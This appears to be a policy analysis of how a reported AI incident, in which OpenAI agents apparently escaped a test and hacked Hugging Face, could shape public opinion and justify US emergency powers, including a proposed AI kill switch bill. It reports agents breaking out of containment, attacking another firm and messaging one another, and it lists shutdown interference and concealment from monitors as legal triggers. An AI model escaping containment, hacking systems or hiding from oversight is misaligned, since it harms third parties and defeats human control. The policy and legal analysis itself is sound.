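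By contrast, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies the Hugging Face attack as "disruption of critical infrastructure". An AI system wrote that assessment, which the OECD says does not represent its official views. "Critical infrastructure" usually suggests power grids and hospitals, so an official could quote this entry accurately and make the attack sound far worse than level 2 does.

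A grade still depends on judgment. The institute treated the incidents as having reached deployment even though they began in tests, and another assessor might disagree. A grade also doesn't show whether an incident is over, so a level 2 incident may have ended weeks ago or still be under way. The institute asked what instructions the testers had given the agents, because the answer would help distinguish behavior that came from the models themselves from behavior caused by badly written rules.

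The institute also found that in all the incidents, the testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A developer can correct all three conditions, which makes it harder to argue that only a takeover would prevent another incident.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. This example uses invented numbers to show why the source of the evidence matters.

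Suppose an AI company announces that one of its agents has broken into another firm, and that the company would gain from the publicity. An observer starts with a 50 percent belief that the break-in happened. The observer thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the company would make this announcement if it were true and a 0.6 chance if it were false. The announcement raises the observer's belief to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent.

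The other firm then publishes its own records of the break-in. The observer puts the chance of seeing such records at 0.8 if the break-in happened and 0.05 if it did not. Belief rises to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.48 / 0.50 = 96 percent.

Without the company's announcement, the victim's records would have raised the observer's estimate from 50 percent to about 94 percent, so the announcement made little difference. This holds only if the records are independent of the company. If the victim was repeating what the company had told it, its statement would add almost nothing.

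The 96 percent also applies only to whether the break-in happened. The victim's records would look much the same whether or not a person had directed the agent. If the chance of seeing those records was 0.8 when the agent acted alone and 0.7 when a person directed it, seeing them would raise a 50 percent belief that the agent acted alone to only 53 percent.

To judge the whole case for a takeover, the observer has to multiply the probabilities of all five claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Suppose these are 96 percent that the break-in happened, 90 percent that an AI did it, 50 percent that no person directed it, 40 percent that the danger continues and 50 percent that a takeover would stop it. The chance that all five are true is

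0.96 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.086, or about 9 percent.

A government may have good reason to act even if some of the five claims are false. If a person directed the attack, for example, the police could arrest that person. But anyone who took the 96 percent as the probability of the whole case for a takeover would overestimate it more than tenfold.

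## Why the public might believe a false claim about AI

Most people who hear that an AI has gone rogue will judge the claim by whether it sounds plausible and whether they trust the person making it, rather than work out the odds that each part is true. In polls from September 2026, most Americans said that AI could endanger humanity, so an official's announcement that a model had escaped would fit what they already believed. But most also distrusted AI companies and disliked how the president was handling AI, so it is hard to predict whom they would believe if a company and the government disagreed.

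### How worried Americans are

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults conducted earlier that month, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were "almost certain" that it could, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

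The wording of survey questions about AI greatly affects the answers. Around the start of April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to pick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. 54 percent picked "cautious" and 47 percent picked "concerned", but only 23 percent picked "scared". YouGov (2023) also asked people how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Someone might answer "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely.

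Many people who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as an urgent issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. In the survey, 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. These people may never demand that the government take over an AI company, but a government that already has the legal power to do so may only need them not to object.

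Americans also worry more about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous AI agents, by 52 percent to 33 percent in a Quinnipiac poll. This could help anyone trying to expose a staged incident, because the true story, that people carried out the attack and blamed an AI, would fit the more common fear.

Most people would struggle to judge the technical evidence for themselves. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 adults whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate. On average, respondents got 48 percent right, about the same as guessing. Daily users of AI did hardly better, at 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics of how it works. The researchers recruited people online without random sampling, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole country.

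### Trust in companies and government

A developer that published its logs to rebut a false accusation would start with little credibility. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The government would start with little public trust on AI. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 36 percent were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In May, CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults and found that about two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC found that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few respondents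 thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

People can distrust AI executives and still believe their warnings. Only 26 percent of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings about human extinction were a marketing stunt, possibly because a warning about one's own product sounds like an admission. If so, a false claim that an AI has gone rogue might be most convincing when it comes from the company that built the model, or when that company has a reason to go along with the government's account.

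Most Americans want the government to act on AI. About 8 in 10 told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and Politico found that 48 percent wanted to pause development outright. But those questions were about rules and pauses, and someone who wants outside experts to test a model may be appalled at officials owning it. An official who cited these figures as support for nationalization would be exaggerating.

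### Opinion before and after July 2026

The Hugging Face attack offers a rough test of how much one alarming event changes public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good baseline. It surveyed a panel of 1,320 adults from June 16 to July 19, ending two days before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68 percent answered "too little", compared with 65 percent in February and March, a difference small enough to be chance. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were also more concerned than excited about AI in a Pew Research Center survey in late June.

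Other pollsters asked similar questions before and after OpenAI's announcement. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a result from May, and YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adult citizens from July 25 to 27, while the story was still recent. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covered Quinnipiac's earlier poll. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026.

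| Opinion | Before the announcement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too fast (Economist/YouGov) | 71% (May 2026) | 63% (July 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

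A change in wording may explain the fall from 71 to 63 percent, and a poll taken four days after the news may have been too early to show its full effect. But AP-NORC got 64 percent on a similar question in October, after the September disclosures, so there is no sign of a jump. Liberals did become much more worried about extinction, but the July attack cannot explain a rise that began before it. YouGov had already found concern rising among Americans generally in 2025.

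General attitudes to AI therefore seem to have changed little, perhaps because so many people were already worried. None of these polls asked whether people believed a particular account of the attack. Someone could have accepted everything OpenAI or a congressman said about the attack without changing their overall view of AI.

### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture an AI that turns on its makers. Films like it might make a rogue-AI story easier to imagine, make people more afraid of AI, or change which policies they support. One of these effects can occur without the others, since a person can vividly picture a robot uprising without being afraid of one.

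The case that imagining an AI revolt makes it seem more likely rests mostly on general psychology. People tend to judge an event as more likely when an example comes easily to mind. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. They then rated the candidate they had imagined as more likely to win. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) applies this kind of research to new technologies and argues that fiction can affect which developments people expect and how they weigh the risks. Both candidates in Carroll's experiment were strong, however, and imagining an AI revolt might do less to persuade someone who thinks it impossible.

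Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether popular films and series affect attitudes to autonomous weapons in a survey experiment published in 2018. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on the weapons and half answered them afterwards, so only the first half had just been thinking about the films. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views.

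Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter concluded that films affect opinion only among such viewers. Few people mentioned science fiction when they could explain their fears in their own words.

A list of film titles is a weaker reminder than watching a film or seeing Terminator pictures on the news for a week. A sample of 1,000 could also miss a small effect. People choose what they watch, so something else about the fans may explain their stronger opposition. The survey was also about weapons that governments would build on purpose, which is quite different from a report that a company's model has escaped.

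Even so, the result about the label agrees with Carpenter's earlier finding that the phrase "killer robots" neither frightened people more nor changed their support for a ban, although it did seem to affect media coverage. Dramatic wording may therefore influence journalists more than their readers, and an official who gives an incident a frightening name might benefit mainly from the press coverage.

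Later studies have found that people who watch more science fiction tend to have different attitudes to AI, but this correlation does not show that the films cause the difference. There is less evidence on human-like descriptions of AI. In a 2024 study, Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people human-like and plainer descriptions of AI products, and the human-like wording did not make people trust the products more overall. The study measured trust in products rather than fear of a rogue agent, but its result is a reason to doubt that words such as "wants" or "decides" strongly affect people's attitudes by themselves.

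Support for a policy seems to respond more to arguments about need. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rose when his surveys presented them as more necessary. If the same is true of emergency measures, a government that wanted to seize a developer would gain more from insisting that only a takeover could stop the developer's model than from comparing the model to the Terminator. The need for a takeover is also the part of the claim for which the public would usually have the least evidence.

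### How the news described the July attack

The Hugging Face attack was a real event that resembled a film plot, and many journalists made the comparison. The title of another entry in the OECD's incident database, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), refers to the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), an August 4 round-up of press comment, asked "Have we lost control?" and said OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". It quoted The Economist as saying the news "sounds like something out of a sci-fi film". In September, the headline of CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) suggested that worse was coming.

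Commentators described the messages that agents had left for one another in grander terms. Higgins quotes the blog post about agent "civilizations" and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages. Tharin Pillay wrote in Time of "a watershed moment for human culture".

At the time, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called such descriptions "dangerously misleading". Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on AI, complained that people build and deploy these systems and then blame "a system from nowhere". In an article that The Week collected, Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai of TechCrunch blamed a "very human mistake".

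The word "society", like "civilization", had some basis but suggested much more than the agents had done. The comparison with Skynet goes further. In the films, Skynet attacks on its own initiative and people cannot simply switch it off. Readers may assume that both were true of OpenAI's agents, but people could simply switch the agents off. With headlines like these, an official could describe an incident accurately and leave the exaggeration to the press.

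### Why people might refuse to believe it

The same imagery can make a claim sound ridiculous. Young and Carpenter describe how supporters of autonomous weapons accused campaigners of using popular culture to "scaremonger". A company accused of losing control of a model could try the same reply, whether or not the accusation was true.

Party loyalty also affects how people respond. On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". An Economist/YouGov poll a week later found that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans rated the risks of AI as very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Rutgers found that between late 2024 and summer 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Democrats'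 and Republicans' knowledge of AI is unlikely to have changed in such opposite ways, so political cues are a plausible explanation, though the survey did not test it.

Those cues have limits. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after Trump's remark and found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Its one-page release doesn't name a pollster. Those Republicans may have heard the president's view and kept their own, or they may not have heard it.

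If Trump announced that a rogue AI was loose, his supporters would have to accept a danger he had recently dismissed. Democrats are more worried about AI, but 95 percent of Democrats in the same poll disapproved of him as president, so they might suspect a trick. The public would more readily believe a president whom both parties trusted on AI, or a false claim that came first from a company, a security agency or a respected scientist.

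Repeated false alarms could also leave people unwilling to believe a true one. Research on tornado warnings, which are often false, is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false warnings. Ten years later, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. People learn within hours whether a tornado warning was right, but an argument about whether an AI was ever out of control can last for months, and each side may remember it as proof that the other cannot be trusted. If investigators exposed a staged incident, the next developer to report a real escape might have trouble getting anyone to act.

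Some people would doubt any official account. In 2016, Chapman University's survey of American fears asked whether the government was concealing what it knew about events including the Kennedy assassination and "the North Dakota crash", which the researchers had made up. About a third of respondents agreed that it was hiding something about the crash. Many of them probably had no belief about a crash and were expressing distrust of the government. Such people could suspect a cover-up whether officials announced a rogue AI or denied one. Even if a developer opened all its logs to investigators, an accuser could tell these people that the important ones were missing.

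## Emergency powers that an AI incident could trigger

A government needs legal authority to take over an AI company, even if the public would not object. Between 1934 and 1977, the US Congress passed several laws that let a president act against private companies in an emergency. A president could use them to freeze some of an AI developer's dealings, direct its work or close its network connections, but none lets a president take ownership of an American AI company against its will. Most of these laws require only a finding by the president, who does not have to prove it to anyone first.

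| Law | Who decides, and on what finding | What it permits | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares an emergency, which the law does not define. | Nothing by itself. It opens powers in other laws. | One year, renewable | The president, or Congress by a resolution the president can veto |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. | Freezing property in which foreigners have an interest and blocking dealings with them | As long as the emergency | The same as above |
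| Defense Production Act, Title I (1950) | The president finds that an order would promote the national defense. No declared emergency is necessary. | Putting government contracts first, and allocating services and facilities | Until the Act expires, currently on December 11, 2026 | The president, or Congress by changing the law or letting it lapse |
| Communications Act, section 706, radio (1934) | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. | Closing or taking over radio stations | As long as the president sees fit, while the emergency lasts | The president, or Congress by changing the law |
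| Communications Act, section 706, wires (1942) | The president proclaims a war or a threat of war. | Closing or taking over wire communication facilities | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | The president, or Congress by resolution |

A company can ask a judge to block an order under any of these laws, but it usually has to obey until the judge does so.

### The National Emergencies Act

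The National Emergencies Act lets a president use well over 100 powers in other laws by declaring an emergency. The Act does not define an emergency, so a president could declare one over a rogue AI without proving that any model had escaped. The president must, however, name the laws the government will use, publish the declaration and send it to Congress.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by passing a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive this way, so Congress now needs a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

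### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

This law, known as IEEPA, is the basis for most US economic sanctions. It requires a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. An American model that escaped from an American company's servers might not qualify. But officials could claim a foreign connection, for example that a foreign group had stolen the weights or that copies were running on servers abroad.

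IEEPA lets the president block transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. The president could use it to stop a developer from serving foreign customers or buying foreign equipment. A government lawyer might also argue that the law covers a developer's own assets if it has foreign investors. The Japanese company SoftBank, for instance, is a major investor in OpenAI. No court has accepted that argument against a frontier developer.

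The government can also freeze property while it is still investigating. The Treasury did this in 2006 to KindHearts, an Ohio charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism. In 2009 a federal judge ruled that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing the charity's assets without a warrant or probable cause. The ruling might help an AI developer challenge a freeze, though KindHearts waited more than three years for it.

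The law also exempts "informational materials." Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are information too, but a court might treat an AI agent that hacks computers differently from a video app.

If a foreign country or foreign citizens have attacked the United States, IEEPA allows the president to take ownership of property belonging to those responsible. A government that falsely blamed a foreign state for an AI attack could use this power against that state's assets, but not against an American developer.

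A president can declare an emergency without identifying a particular attack. Trump did so in a May 2020 order on the bulk-power system, the power plants and long-distance lines that supply the electricity grid. He found that foreign adversaries were creating and exploiting weaknesses in the system, declared an emergency and restricted purchases of foreign equipment. On August 26, 2026, he again declared an emergency over the bulk-power system. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) opens by citing the Constitution and IEEPA as the sources of his authority.

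A declaration about AI could likewise describe a general danger from foreign misuse of American models. The president would not need to stage an incident to satisfy the law, but might still want one to persuade Congress, the courts and the officials who would have to carry out the orders.

### The Defense Production Act

Officials can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) without showing that an AI did anything wrong. According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, a president can require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts when "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Title I of the DPA also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department rules, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for the government, or to take or refrain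 from a particular action.

Read broadly, the Defense Production Act (DPA) could let officials reserve part of a data center for military work, or even order a developer to stop training a model. Officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, but the Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Trump believed the DPA and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tried these laws on frontier models.

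The Act has a stricter test for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing serious hardship in that market. Chips might pass this test during a shortage, but a trained model would be harder to call scarce because its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

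Findings under the Defense Production Act can be very short. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a memorandum of June 11, 2026, in which Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". This wording comes from a part of the Act on voluntary agreements between companies. The word "may" lets a president make the finding before any harm has occurred.

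Critics argue that presidents have interpreted national defense too broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool that both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. Presidents have invoked it for vaccines, clean energy and natural gas. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. But Congress has generally supported the Act's use, and a law that covered only weapons would have been little help in the pandemic.

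The Act is temporary, and Congress has so far extended it only to December 11, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that Congress had earlier moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the later stopgap spending law, says the law extends the Act for as long as the stopgap lasts. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2.

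By the end of November, Congress had not passed another extension. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers expected a new stopgap until February or March, which could extend the DPA again. If Congress misses the deadline, a president would lose most of the Act's powers, including the Title I powers over contracts and services. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A frightening AI incident during a lapse would give Congress a strong reason to restore the powers quickly.

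Congress is also considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would extend the law to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), control over a material's civilian distribution could last at most a year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress that this was essential.

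These limits would be a modest safeguard, because a president can declare a national emergency alone. They could also make an AI incident more useful as a pretext. A president can now use Title I without any emergency, but under the bill would have to declare one before using it against a developer, and would probably want an event to justify the declaration.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

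Section 706 comes closer than any other existing power to letting a president shut down networks. Its radio provisions apply in any national emergency the president proclaims, but they cover wireless equipment. The wire provisions matter more for AI, because data centers depend on cables. Congress added them in January 1942, just after the United States entered the Second World War. They let a president close a wire communication facility, remove its equipment or put a government department in control of it.

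The president can use the wire provisions only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. A company's escaped model would not obviously qualify, but an attack that officials blamed on a foreign state might. This gives a dishonest official a reason to blame a foreign government as well as an AI.

It is unclear how much of a data center the section covers. The legal definition of wire communication includes facilities used to transmit messages, which probably covers the cables and network equipment. Servers that train a model mostly perform calculations, so a developer could argue that they fall outside the definition. Closing the connections would still cut off the model's users and stop any agents working through that data center, but would not affect copies elsewhere.

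The government must pay the owners fair compensation. Congress can end wartime control of wire communications by a resolution that does not need the president's signature, but that check might not survive a court challenge after the Supreme Court's 1983 decision.

### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared that a steel shortage would endanger the troops, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. This was commandeering rather than nationalization, since the companies still owned the mills.

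The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and found no basis for the seizure in either. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation" and probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

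*Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle for a president who seized an AI developer without relying on any law. The DPA originally let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered the procedure too slow and did not use it. Congress let the power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court could take the expiry as a sign that Congress does not want presidents to have this power.

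The case offers less protection if a president relies on a law that plausibly covers the order. The Court ruled that Truman lacked the authority to act, without deciding whether he was right about the danger to the troops. Its February 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs similarly concerned what the law permits rather than whether an emergency existed. A president who exaggerated an AI incident might therefore lose in court for relying on the wrong law, but would be less likely to lose because of the exaggeration.

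At least one law, the Military Selective Service Act, still allows a president to order goods for the armed forces and seize a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. The act covers "articles or materials", so it fits a chip factory better than a company that sells access to a model.

The Supreme Court decided the steel case 55 days after the seizure, which is fast for a major lawsuit, and the government could return the mills in much the same condition. If a government seized an AI developer's computers and copied its model weights in that time, it could keep the copy even after returning the computers.

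### The 2026 executive order, accord and task force

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. His administration then developed a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it by October 13. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, describes the framework as a licensing system in practice and points out that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it.

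If developers do not know what the framework requires, they will struggle to show that officials have applied it unfairly. Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of dangerous capabilities could help attackers. But they could publish the procedure, including who decides and how a company can appeal, without revealing the tests.

On September 29 the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president emphasized that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them. An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers they already have, but cannot give them new powers over private companies. An accord depends on the companies' consent, although a company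 that sells to the government or fears regulation may find it hard to refuse.

The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Like the order, a task force cannot seize a company on its own authority. But it could influence what the president hears about an incident, and an intelligence official may be better able than most to tell whether a foreign state was behind an attack.

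### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, made the clearest proposal for an AI emergency power. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a bill that would let the government slow or shut down AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power as covering models that the government "deems too dangerous".

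The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Officials could not shut down a model simply because it might be dangerous, but three of the four kinds of covered incident require no actual harm.

| Covered incident | What the secretary would have to determine |
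|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system |
| Serious harm | The system's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment | The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism |
| Loss of control | The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend |

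The bill sets no standard of proof for any of these. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but neither could veto it, and no independent expert would have to examine the evidence. Outsiders can confirm death and damage fairly easily, but concealment of an "intention" is much harder to confirm or disprove, since even researchers with full access to a model may disagree about whether it had one.

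The bill also does not clearly require an AI to have acted alone. The first kind of incident could include one in which an employee interfered with a shutdown. The second kind requires conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", and the secretary might argue that an attack ordered by a criminal qualifies because the developer did not intend it. A government could then shut down a model over a human attack without having to claim falsely that the AI was behind it.

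The secretary would not have to show that the danger was continuing, either. An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a full shutdown over something that ended weeks ago, but the secretary would be the first to judge whether an order was proportionate, too.

Once the secretary issued an order, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would remain in force during that time, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the court would have no deadline to rule. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

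The maximum penalty for violating an order is $20 million a day, so a company that refused to comply for the first seven days could owe $140 million. The government would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing the penalty. Even a company that was sure the claim was false would have a strong reason to comply before disputing it.

The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million in compute to develop. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules on which companies and incidents the law covers. Officials could therefore broaden or narrow the power after Congress voted on it.

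Some of the bill's provisions would help expose a false claim. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the model did), and the secretary would have to report to Congress on the reasons for the order. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, and non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Unless Congress or the company published the evidence, outsiders would have little to examine.

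### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The printed text of the July 23 bill is dated July 13, so a draft existed eight days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, although the press presented the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure. This is normal in Congress, where members often wait for an event that will draw attention to a bill.

The bill's text does not settle whether it would have applied to the attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that the whole run was a structured test, and the government could reply that an attack on another company's systems was no longer part of it. The government's reading seems closer to the bill's purpose and to its definition of red-teaming, which requires a "controlled environment".

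Like the similar exception in SB 53, the exclusion protects developers that provoke bad behavior to study it, but it would not stop a developer that concealed the test.

### The arguments for and against a kill switch

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to stop them. On August 6, in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he urged Congress to pass the bill that year, saying that advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a report republished by Lieu's office, adds that many companies have agreed to show new models to federal agencies, but no law requires them to.

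There is a strong case for some power of this kind. A developer might not notice that its agents are attacking someone, as happened at OpenAI for about a week, or might hesitate to switch off a profitable product. Under current law, officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to adapt laws written for wars, sanctions and military supplies. A specific law could instead give them a defined procedure and a limited set of remedies.

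The main objection to the shutdown power is that the government might misuse it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The objection applies to any administration, because future ones would inherit the power. An official might also gain from a threat without carrying it out, as Rozenshtein argued about the February threat against Anthropic.

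Hugging Face's chief executive was also ambivalent about the kill switch, though he wanted mandatory public reporting of such attacks, according to the New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. His company depends on open models, so it has its own reasons to prefer disclosure to shutdown orders.

Congress could reduce the risk of misuse without giving up the power. For example, it could make orders expire after a few days unless a judge extended them, and require the secretary to show the judge the evidence. This would delay a shutdown in a genuine emergency very little, because the order could still take effect at once.

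Amodei's proposed law would rely partly on tests that other experts could repeat, which would make it harder to invent a danger. But the law would not replace an emergency power, because a model might pass every test and still cause harm later.

### California's existing powers

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's emergency laws also matter. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, relies on reporting rules and fines and does not authorize shutting down a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

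The state's general emergency law goes much further than SB 53. The governor can declare a state of emergency over "extreme peril" to people or property, and the law lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. The governor can then commandeer private property or personnel the state needs for its response, and the state must pay for their use. In March 2020, Newsom prepared to use this power to take over hotels for Covid-19 patients. The legislature can end the emergency by a vote that the governor cannot veto.

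A governor might try to use this law to take temporary control of a developer's computers after a cyberattack, though nobody has tested it in this way. The developer would probably argue that the state did not need the computers to deal with the emergency, and federal officials might object if they were doing military work.

### Britain and China

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader than any single US emergency law, but its powers expire sooner. The monarch, on the government's advice, can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. A senior minister can make them instead if waiting would be dangerous. Threats to human welfare include disruption of communications, energy or money supplies, so a large AI attack could qualify.

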